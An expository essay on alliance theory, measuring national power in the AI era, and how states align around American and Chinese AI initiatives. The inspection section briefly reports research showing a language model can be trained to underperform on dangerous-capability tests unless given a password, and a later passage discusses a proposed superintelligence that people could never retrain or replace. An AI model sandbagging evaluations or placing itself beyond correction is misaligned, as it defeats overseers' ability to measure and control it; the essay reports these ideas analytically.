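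Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that cause and effect may be reversed. Great powers adopted offensive plans partly because they had exposed allies to protect, and an army that can only defend its own border is little use to those allies. The historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany wanted a war in 1914, in which case Austria-Hungary hardly dragged it in. Christensen and Snyder reply that even Fischer's followers don't think Germany wanted a world war.

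### How often alliances drag states into war

Critics of American alliances, such as the think tank Defense Priorities, warn that protected allies behave like "reckless drivers". Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked for conflicts since 1945 that the United States might have avoided without allies. He found only five candidates and thought even these doubtful: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. The United States is so much stronger than its allies that it can write loopholes into treaties, evade costly obligations and hold its partners back. In Beckley's view, Americans should blame their own leaders for foolish wars.

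Five cases is a small number, but one of them is the Vietnam War, in which about 58,000 Americans died. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner's remark that this is "a pretty big exception". South Vietnam was covered by a protocol to the South-East Asian defence treaty of 1954 but never joined the treaty, so a count limited to formal allies would miss some of the risk of being dragged in.

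In the review essay *Do Alliances Entangle?* (2016), Lind praised Beckley's article but disputed its argument. One problem with that argument is that an alliance can change what a government sees as its own interest. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the critics' concerns, along with the fear that the United States will fight to protect its reputation for keeping promises. A president who goes to war for NATO's credibility is pursuing an American interest, but that interest wouldn't exist without NATO.

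There is also a bias in the other direction. Brands and Feaver (2017) argue that the costs and risks of American alliances are easier to see than the benefits, and a war that an alliance prevented doesn't appear in any count. Beckley's result seems sound for the United States, but most of the reasons he gives are advantages that only the stronger partner has. Australia, a weaker partner, sent troops to Vietnam and Iraq at least partly to keep its American protection.

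### How often allies keep their promises

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances vary widely. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that states had honoured 27 per cent of the alliances tested by war. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked what each treaty required and arrived at about 75 per cent for the years 1816 to 1944. Many apparent defaulters had never promised to fight in the circumstances that arose. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the data to 2003 and found that states had kept their commitments about half the time, with rates of 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards.

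The last figure probably understates how reliable alliances are, because these studies count only alliances that a war tested. An aggressor prefers victims whose allies it expects to stay away, so the most reliable alliances are the least likely to be in the sample. NATO never had to defend a member against a Soviet attack, so the studies don't count it as a kept promise during the Cold War.

States also adjust to partners they don't trust. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that unreliable states tend to end up in alliances with several members, where one member breaking its commitment does less harm, and that their partners form extra alliances as a precaution. This may be why having unreliable allies doesn't seem to lead to more wars. To judge reliability in advance, scholars usually look at shared interests and values, relative strength, location and domestic institutions.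 Vobolevicius adds trade between the allies.

### Promises that encourage risk

Economists call it "moral hazard" when insured people take more risks because somebody else will bear part of the loss. An ally's promise can have the same effect. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) accept this but argue that moral hazard can make the allies safer.

Suppose a state holds a province worth 100 that its neighbour wants, and each would lose 40 in a war, whoever won. Alone, the state would win 30 per cent of the time, so fighting would be worth −10 on average and it would do better to hand the province over. With an ally's help it would win 70 per cent of the time, and fighting would be worth 30. The state would now resist a demand, and the neighbour would expect −10 from the resulting war, so it makes no demand. The ally avoids having to fight because its promise has made the state more willing to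 do so. Benson and colleagues call the allies' gain from avoiding conflict a "deterrence surplus".

With the same promise, the state could also expect to gain 30 by attacking the neighbour and seizing a similar province. The usual remedy is to promise help only if the neighbour attacks first. The state can then still count on support when defending its own province, but if it attacked, it would fight alone and again expect −10.

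Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a conditional treaty in 1879 that obliged each to help if Russia attacked the other. Zagare and Kilgour think it deterred Russia and encouraged Austria-Hungary to settle its differences with Russia, and by 1881 all three empires belonged to one league. But in July 1914 Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia whatever the consequences, which the treaty did not require. Conditions restrain an ally only as long as its protector insists on them. Italy insisted on the terms of its own alliance with Austria-Hungary and stayed neutral on the ground that Austria-Hungary had started the war.

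A condition is also hard to apply when each side says that the other attacked first, or when an ally provokes the attack. A protector can ask for a veto instead. When the United States signed a defence treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan in 1954, the two governments agreed in an exchange of notes that force would be used only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. After that treaty ended, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 left it deliberately unclear when the United States would fight. This vagueness discourages recklessness in Taipei, but China may take it for reluctance.

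### American promises since 2025

American allies have had more reason to fear abandonment since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March he suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and said he wouldn't defend NATO members that spent too little. In June NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Snyder would expect dependent allies to do this to keep their protector, but the weapons this money buys would also help them manage without it. Friedrich Merz had said in February, on the night he won the German election, that Europe should achieve independence from the United States.

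South Koreans have similar doubts. In a survey experiment there, Leppo found that unreliable partners reduced people's trust in an alliance and made them want less military integration with the ally. France responded to an unreliable partner in 1912 by moving closer to it, but South Korea may have an alternative that France lacked, which is to build its own nuclear weapons. About three-quarters of respondents wanted the country to have them in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul. Saudi Arabia, which relies on American protection without a defence treaty, sought additional protection by signing a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan in September 2025.

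Allies also still fear entrapment. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was pressing Japan and Australia to say what they would do in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Australia answered that the government of the day would decide. The United States was asking both allies for a commitment that it had not made itself.

Denmark has a problem that Snyder's table doesn't cover. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. Snyder assumed that the danger comes from the adversary, and that the worst an ally can do is leave or start a war. If an ally wants a state's territory, a closer alliance may make it harder for that state to refuse.

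## Measuring power when it comes from AI

A state can balance against the strongest power only if it can tell which power that is. Scholars disagree about how to measure the strength of states, and AI adds a kind of strength that is harder to observe than armies or steelworks.

### Is China stronger than the United States?

Most statistical studies of war use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and builds the index from six components. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total:

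CINC = (share of military spending + military personnel + iron and steel production + energy consumption + total population + urban population) ÷ 6

The table applies the formula to rough shares for 2024, using spending figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and steel figures from the World Steel Association.

| Component | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 12% | 37% |
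| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 53% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 16% |
| Total population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| **Average** | **23%** | **12%** |

China already led in 2007, when the official scores were 0.199 for China and 0.142 for the United States. Much of the lead comes from steel, which is a weaker indicator of military strength now than it was in 1914, but China would still lead by about 17 to 14 without it. The index is also sensitive to mistakes. A typing error in the number of Russian soldiers for 2000 raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11 until Correlates of War corrected it.

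Michael Beckley objects that CINC counts a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and care for its people. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head, because countries with richer populations have more left over. Nineteenth-century China, for example, had a larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars to it.

Beckley's formula is the same as GDP squared divided by population. The International Monetary Fund estimates that in 2025 the United States had a GDP of $30.6 trillion, or about $89,600 per head, and China had $19.4 trillion, or about $13,800 per head. By Beckley's measure, that makes the United States ten times as powerful as China. Adjusting for lower prices in China reduces the ratio to 2.3.

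Squaring GDP also magnifies any error in it. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, gives the example of Nigeria, whose measured GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 when statisticians updated their method. That revision multiplied Nigeria's power score under Beckley's formula by 3.6.

Whether America's allies are balancing or bandwagoning depends on how power is measured. Japan and Australia have sided with the United States, which is balancing if China is the strongest power, as it is on CINC. Waltz would call it bandwagoning if the United States is the strongest, as it is on Beckley's measure. The date when China overtakes the United States also depends on the measure. China has been ahead for decades on CINC, but *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) forecasts that it will move ahead before 2060 in 26 scenarios, most often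 in the early 2040s.

One way to choose between measures is to see which best predicts who wins. Scholars usually compare two states by the capability ratio, which is A's CINC score divided by the sum of A's and B's. On the figures in the table, China's ratio against the United States is 0.66. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes. They used machine learning to estimate a score from the same data:

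Score of A against B = probability that A wins, given the six components for A and for B

A program trained on past disputes predicted dispute outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio, because it could learn how much each component of power matters instead of weighting them equally. But it can't learn how much AI matters until AI has made a difference in enough disputes.

Even a good measure of power may not explain much about war. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online chapter for students, compared pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and found that the stronger state was more likely to start a confrontation, but that very unequal pairs fought less. These findings, which the chapter presents as contradictory, could both be true if most fights are between near equals and the slightly stronger state usually starts them. But in both tests, relative power made only a negligible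 difference to the chance of conflict.

Kitchen thinks any single score for national power is a mistake, because different contests need different resources and a state can't easily convert one resource into another. He would measure power separately for each kind of contest, after working out how the relevant resource produces its effect and whether to compare states by rank, by the size of the gap between them or by their distance from the frontier. Nobody has settled how AI produces its effect or which of these comparisons matters for it.

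### What the AI figures leave out

As a measure of power, computing capacity is AI's closest equivalent to steel production. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance of the large AI computing clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Those clusters made up perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so secret or unreported ones could change these shares.

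Such an estimate assigns each cluster to the country where it is located, which may not be the country that controls it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories. Noetra plans a cluster in Japan with about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, which will leave it exposed to American export rules. Chinese companies have meanwhile rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Counting clusters by owner would resolve some of these cases, but it would not show who is using the chips or who could cut off the supply.

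The American lead looks far larger when measured by investment. The Stanford AI Index, which Brookings cites, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure omits much of the money that the state directs. Brookings also expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. But spending measures inputs, and it rises when a project runs over budget, as Kitchen notes of military budgets. Chinese models could hardly be so close to American ones if money translated directly into capability.

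Counting models gives a narrower gap. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, credits the United States with 59 in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with 8. But a model that barely qualifies counts as much as the best in the world. Test scores avoid this problem, but developers may train their models for the tests, and a high score in mathematics doesn't show how useful a model would be to an army or a steel company.

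Epoch AI has also converted differences in scores into time, and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in points, but its significance depends on how fast capability grows. A country seven months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every seven months, but only a quarter if it doubles every three and a half.

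A country's share of AI talent depends on whether one counts researchers by where they trained or where they work. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. These figures are old and omit engineers who don't publish. Researchers can also move, so a change in visa rules could shift the balance faster than building a factory could.

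Research partnerships might show which countries are likely to share knowledge. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the number of joint papers between countries with the number expected from each country's total. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17. Over the two decades to 2021, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. Both still relied on the United States for their security, so joint papers are a poor guide to which side a state will take in a conflict.

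A country that controls a chokepoint has more power than its size suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly nine-tenths of those chips. South Korea leads in the memory those chips need. In coalition theory, a country is a veto player if no coalition can win without it, however few resources it has. The Netherlands would be close to one if winning meant building new frontier chips. But American rules also cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology, so the Dutch don't control this chokepoint alone. A chokepoint also blocks only future supplies, because chips a rival already owns will keep working.

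Adoption measures how much a country uses AI, and here the ranking changes again. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan. But many of these robots use little AI. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th in the world, and the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64 per cent. The Emirates mostly use other countries' models, so their high adoption does not make them the leading AI power.

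### Why the leader may be hard to identify

The scores and lags above cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, and a government could keep one secret for much longer. A state might therefore be well ahead of where the published scores place it.

Governments have misjudged a rival's technology before. In a report dated 20 September 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. The mistake didn't last long because American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion. A new AI model produces no comparable airborne evidence, so rivals might learn of it only from how its owner used it.

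The rankings of public models also change quickly. On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, had taken first place on its index. By 17 November the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A company that chose a partner because it had the best model could have seen that partner overtaken within three weeks. The change mattered less to a state choosing between countries, because all three developers are American.

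A rival can also copy capability without taking it away from the owner. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to develop it. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is slower and less complete but requires no break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Copying makes a lead less threatening because others can catch up cheaply, but it doesn't reduce the value of the leader's computing capacity, since a rival with few chips can run only a few copies.

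Finally, a government may not be able to use its companies' power. In June 2026 an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the controls. The order shows that the government can stop a company from supplying foreigners, even when Americans lose access too, but not that it can make a company build what it wants or work as the military wants. Counting every American company's models as American power assumes that the government can do both.

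### Choosing partners without knowing who is ahead

Hidden capability gives a coalition a reason to include partners it doesn't seem to need, which is a version of Riker's information effect. Suppose A has a measured strength of 40, while B, C and D have 25, 20 and 15. B and C together have 45, enough to defeat A without D. But A may have an unreleased model that raises its real strength to 50, in which case they need D.

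If partners share the winnings in proportion to strength and get nothing when they lose, B would receive 56 per cent without D and 42 per cent with it. B does better to leave D out only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that A has no hidden model. The same threshold applies to C. More generally, a coalition of strength W gains by admitting a partner of strength d when

chance of winning without the partner ÷ chance of winning with it < W ÷ (W + d)

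The coalition's three members would be protecting themselves against a mistake in the published figures, though an observer who knew only those figures would call the coalition oversized.

When rankings change quickly, there is reason to wait before choosing a side. Suppose a state gains 100 if it joins today's leader and that leader stays in front, but only 20 if a rival overtakes the leader. If the state waits until the winner is clear, it gains 70, because latecomers have to accept worse terms. The state should join now only if today's leader has a better than 62.5 per cent chance of staying ahead. Hedging, which is one way to wait, makes more sense when choosing between AI companies, whose rankings changed within weeks in the autumn of 2026, than between the United States and China, whose order at the frontier has been stable since 2023.

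Waiting is dangerous if the leader may soon be impossible to catch. Suppose B, C and D hold 60 together and can restrain A now, which would reduce their total to 50. If they wait, they keep all 60 unless A makes a breakthrough, after which it can leave them with only 20. Acting now gives them more on average if the chance of a breakthrough is above 25 per cent. A could promise not to exploit its lead, but the others would have little reason to believe it because of the commitment problem.

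An uncertain state should choose between waiting and acting early based on whether it can still change course after the leader has moved further ahead. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until no coalition could match it, which favours early action. If others keep copying the leader, a state loses little by waiting. The fairly steady Chinese lag since 2023 favours the second possibility, though it is not evidence about secret models or about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

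Some proposals for early action go beyond alliances. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. A state can carry out this threat in time only if it knows how far the project has progressed. If it misjudges a project's progress, it may attack one that poses no immediate danger or fail to stop one that does.

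States also have reasons to mislead each other about their power. A leading state that wants partners may exaggerate its capability, because states that bandwagon for profit look for a likely winner. One that fears a hostile coalition may prefer to seem weaker than it is. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the boasts helped to provoke the United States into balancing against it by expanding its own missile programme. In September 1961 American intelligence, by then using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

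### What inspection could settle

The satellites ended that particular fear, though the arms race continued. Supporters of verification hope for something similar in AI. Inspectors could count chips, measure data centres' electricity use and check records of large training runs. If B and C could confirm that A had no hidden model, they would not need D. If all the others could see that A was not about to pull far ahead, they would have less reason to rush into an alliance against it. The benefit could be large, since in Savic and Shirkey's models doubts about capabilities did more harm than doubts about intentions.

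Chips are only an input, however. A developer with better methods can get more out of the same number of chips, and running a stolen model takes far less computing capacity than training it did. Inspectors could test the models directly, but a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can be trained to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplies a password.

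Inspection may also make the inspected state less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but the same information can help an enemy plan an attack. An inspector who learns where a data centre is and how it works also learns how to sabotage it or steal its models. Monitoring from outside, such as measuring electricity use, gives a potential attacker less information but also reveals less about the models inside.

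Accurate information will not always calm states down. If inspectors reported that A would be beyond anyone's reach within a year, its rivals would know how long they had left to stop it.

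## How states are aligning over AI

Governments are already choosing partners, although nobody can measure exactly how far ahead the United States is in AI. The theories described so far disagree about which partners they should choose. The table assumes that the United States leads, China is close behind, and most other governments are middle powers with substantial resources but no chance of matching either.

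| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Waltz's balance of power | Middle powers side with China, the weaker of the two leaders |
| Walt's balance of threat | Each sides against the leader that threatens it more, even if that leader is the weaker one |
| Schweller's bandwagoning for profit | States that want more than they have join the leader that offers them most |
| Levy and Thompson on sea power | States side with a leader that wants their trade and not their land |
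| Riker's size principle | Each leader admits only the partners it needs |

### Who has joined the United States

The main American-led group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven original signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF.

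Japan and India joined Pax Silica, siding with the United States, the stronger AI power, against China, the more threatening one. China claims islands that Japan controls, and its soldiers fought India's on their disputed border in 2020. Japan and India's choice goes against Waltz's prediction that states join the weaker side, but it fits Walt's prediction that they balance against the greatest threat.

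Japan's choice is weak evidence of how AI affects alignment, because Japan had already been an American ally for more than seventy years. Brookings describes joining a framework run from Washington as the default for middle powers that haven't built their own. India is a better test because it has no alliance with the United States and the founders left it out at first. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica*, an analysis written before India joined, attributed the exclusion to India's lack of frontier capability at any critical stage of chip production.

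Signing Pax Silica's founding declaration commits a government to little. Elcano describes the declaration as non-binding and finds no new chip policy in it. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much it had spent. Divided equally among 25 members, the whole sum would come to $10 million each, too little to be much of a side payment.

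Lost sales are stronger evidence of alignment. ASML stopped selling advanced machines to China, and South Korean companies limited upgrades to their Chinese plants. But both acted under American pressure, and Schweller would call that capitulation. The main burden of alignment may also be domestic. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

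Riker's principle fits the original group better than the present one. Elcano argues that the United States chose members for the bottlenecks they control, and American officials compared the group to the G7. The group then more than tripled in size. If members share only a declaration, this growth is unsurprising, because a new member takes nothing from the others. In a chip shortage, however, members would compete for priority, and Elcano expects Washington to serve "allies", which help to make the technology, before "clients", which only buy it.

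On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a more demanding text, the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists their commitments, including a common way of identifying sensitive technologies and stronger enforcement of the rules that protect them. The ten don't include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which a leader choosing only essential partners would have wanted first, so the group doesn't closely fit Riker's smaller coalition.

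The Gulf states' deals with American AI companies fit Schweller's theory best. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the Emirates supplied capital and energy and gave up hope of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. Elcano reports that they also took clear steps away from China. They weren't balancing against China, since it doesn't threaten them, but they need American protection from Iran, which gave them another reason to accept Washington's terms.

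### China's organisation and the states in between

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the 29 founders. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, later contrasted this kind of openness with the San Francisco Declaration, which it called an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

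Russia's membership comes closest to balancing against the United States. Most of the other members look more like they are hedging or seeking cheap technology, because WAICO's stated aims are cooperation and safe, fair AI, and members don't have to give up American suppliers. Four of the five founders named above border China. Walt expected neighbours to normally fear a strong land power, but he also expected very weak ones to give in to it, as Laos may have done. Pakistan has long relied on China against India.

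Kazakhstan is the clearest hedger because it signed both Pax Silica and the WAICO agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, publicly praised China's leadership in founding WAICO, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) records.

The European Union is harder to classify. It signed Pax Silica in June 2026, although France had at first opposed the idea, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) links the signature to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". A month later the Commission invited bids to build up to seven very large AI data centres. The plan includes up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. This resembles internal balancing, but the sums are far too small to counter American power. The plan makes more sense as insurance against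 abandonment by the United States, though that insurance would be incomplete if the centres run on American chips.

Canada supports a national developer, Cohere, and France supports Mistral. Chatham House thinks both companies could also take part in joint projects. A jointly governed model, similar to the aircraft maker Airbus, was still an aspiration when Chatham House wrote in early 2026. Governments' talk of such a model is weak evidence of balancing until they commit money to one.

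British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact", whose core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). The compact would also call for incident reports and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Because it is not aimed at any state, Schroeder would have called it an attempt to "transcend" the conflict with rules, rather than balancing or bandwagoning.

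Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. That role will be difficult, because Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before he set out the compact. When Britain held the balance in Europe, it could join either side, but it can't plausibly threaten to join China now.

### Pressure from both leaders

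In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a broader American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft described Pax Silica as a commitment that members could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". WAICO was the obvious target, but the wording could also cover a project among American allies. Nobody has confirmed that the department sent the letter, but if it did, Kazakhstan would have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO.

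On the day of the San Francisco Declaration, the United States announced a new rule on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in other countries. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

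The same rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Singapore had helped found Pax Silica and signed the new declaration that same day, while Indonesia had helped found WAICO. The rule treats them alike because it is meant to prevent smuggling, but a government deciding whether to align with Washington may conclude that aligning brings little benefit. The United States had also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica.

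China's proposed controls are narrower in that they exempt technology already public through open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported this exemption in an October draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and computing clusters. China could therefore restrict its most sensitive work and still attract partners with free models.

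### What would count as winning?

No number of signatures on an AI agreement secures a win the way a parliamentary majority does for a cabinet. The partners a leading state needs depend on its aim.

| Aim | Indispensable partners |
|---|---|
| Make the most advanced chips | Whoever controls a stage that nobody else can perform |
| Keep those chips from China | The same suppliers, and every country where Chinese companies could rent the chips |
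| Supply most of the world's AI | No particular country, so the number and wealth of customers matter |
| Limit dangerous AI everywhere | The United States and China, since either could carry on alone |

American AI companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Japanese specialty chemicals, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. If none of these five countries can be replaced, they can make advanced chips together, but no four of them can, and further members would add nothing. Each of the five is then a veto player, so the smallest winning coalition depends on which countries are indispensable.

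Game theorists often measure a player's bargaining power by its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to a coalition's value when players join one at a time in random order. Each of the five countries has a Shapley value of one-fifth, although the Dutch economy is less than a twentieth the size of the American one. The Netherlands would lose most of its bargaining power if a sixth country learned to make equally good lithography machines. The two would then have values of only one-thirtieth each, while each of the other four would rise to seven-thirtieths.

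Few real chokepoints are this complete. Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65 per cent of the market, but the remaining suppliers could often expand. The American company Micron makes the memory that AI chips use, so the United States could still make some chips without South Korea, though far fewer. The United States also has leverage over the Dutch veto beyond its export rules, because ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are vulnerable because they rely on American military support.

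China has already used a chokepoint to win a concession from the United States. It refines almost 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the two countries then struck a bargain in which China suspended the controls and the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. China needed no allies to do this. Middle powers would have to act together more often, because most of them control only one stage of the supply chain and are vulnerable at several others.

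### Is the AI leader like a sea power?

Levy and Thompson found that great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Extending their finding to AI is an inference, but a reasonable one as long as an AI leader mainly wants customers. American companies need foreign buyers, and many governments want American models and protection. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* stresses that Pax Silica aims to build an economic order as well as to deny technology to China.

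The growth of Pax Silica is consistent with this comparison but is a weak test of it, because many members were already American allies. States far from China with no American alliance would be a better test. If the comparison holds, they should trade with whichever leading power offers better terms and see little need to balance against either.

Sea powers could also cut off trade, which neutral states resented. In 1780, during the American War of Independence, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to protect their ships from British interference. They wanted to keep trading, not to overthrow British sea power. Middle powers that want guaranteed access to American AI are in a similar position. If the comparison holds, some would form leagues to protect their access as customers, while others would follow the United States.

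If AI let its owner dominate other countries on land, fear would be a better guide than trade to the choices of weaker states. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could leave the United States producing 99 per cent of world output. Other states would then have to trust it not to use the military power that came with such wealth, just as a weak state has to trust a neighbour with a huge army.

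### Five plans for middle powers

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to focus on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, a field in which they could even lead. This is much cheaper than building models, and much of the benefit of a new technology goes to those who use it well. But it leaves the supplier in control, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026. Switching suppliers also becomes harder once a country's data and skills depend on one system. Anton Leicht has since suggested offering American companies data centres in return for the same access that American customers get. The companies would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions, but they would still have to comply with any that were imposed, as Anthropic did in June.

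The Chatham House paper describes four routes to "sovereign AI", meaning more national control over the technology. A country can specialise in something others need, but it has to guess what they will need and keep foreigners from buying the companies that provide it, as Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014. It can align with one leader in AI and risk that leader changing its mind. It can share projects with other countries, which reduces the cost but slows decisions. Or it can hedge by using several suppliers, which takes expertise and may make all of them suspicious.

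Chatham House's example of hedging is Japan, which combines American chips and models with its own. This spreads Japan's technical risk, but it isn't hedging between rival powers, since Japan is firmly on the American side. The main difficulty with all four routes is that they need the leaders to tolerate them. If Washington enforced the draft letter, it could close both the sharing and hedging routes at once.

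Shared projects also need customers. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Brookings suggests that governments commit part of their ordinary purchasing to joint suppliers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 per cent would be worth €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the new data centres.

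Under Forethought's plan, middle powers would help the United States beat China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, including for their armed forces. They would keep the option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused the deal. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so they could retaliate if the United States broke its promise. As a last safeguard, the United States would build superintelligence that refused to help it crush other countries.

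This plan addresses the commitment problem, but its threat isn't very credible. Suppose Japan values guaranteed American access at 100, unreliable American access at 40 and dependence on China at 20. Japan would stay with the United States even if access were unreliable, and Washington would know this. The threat might work better coming from a country that China doesn't menace. Forethought acknowledges that the last safeguard binds the United States only if Americans can never retrain or replace the AI, which would mean permanently giving it military and political power.

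Allies could act more independently by building a frontier model themselves. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. His ideal group is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, which would spend about a third of 1 per cent of their combined GDP each year. If Britain, Japan and South Korea preferred their own deals with Washington, the rest would have to pay considerably more, and each member would be tempted to let the others pay.

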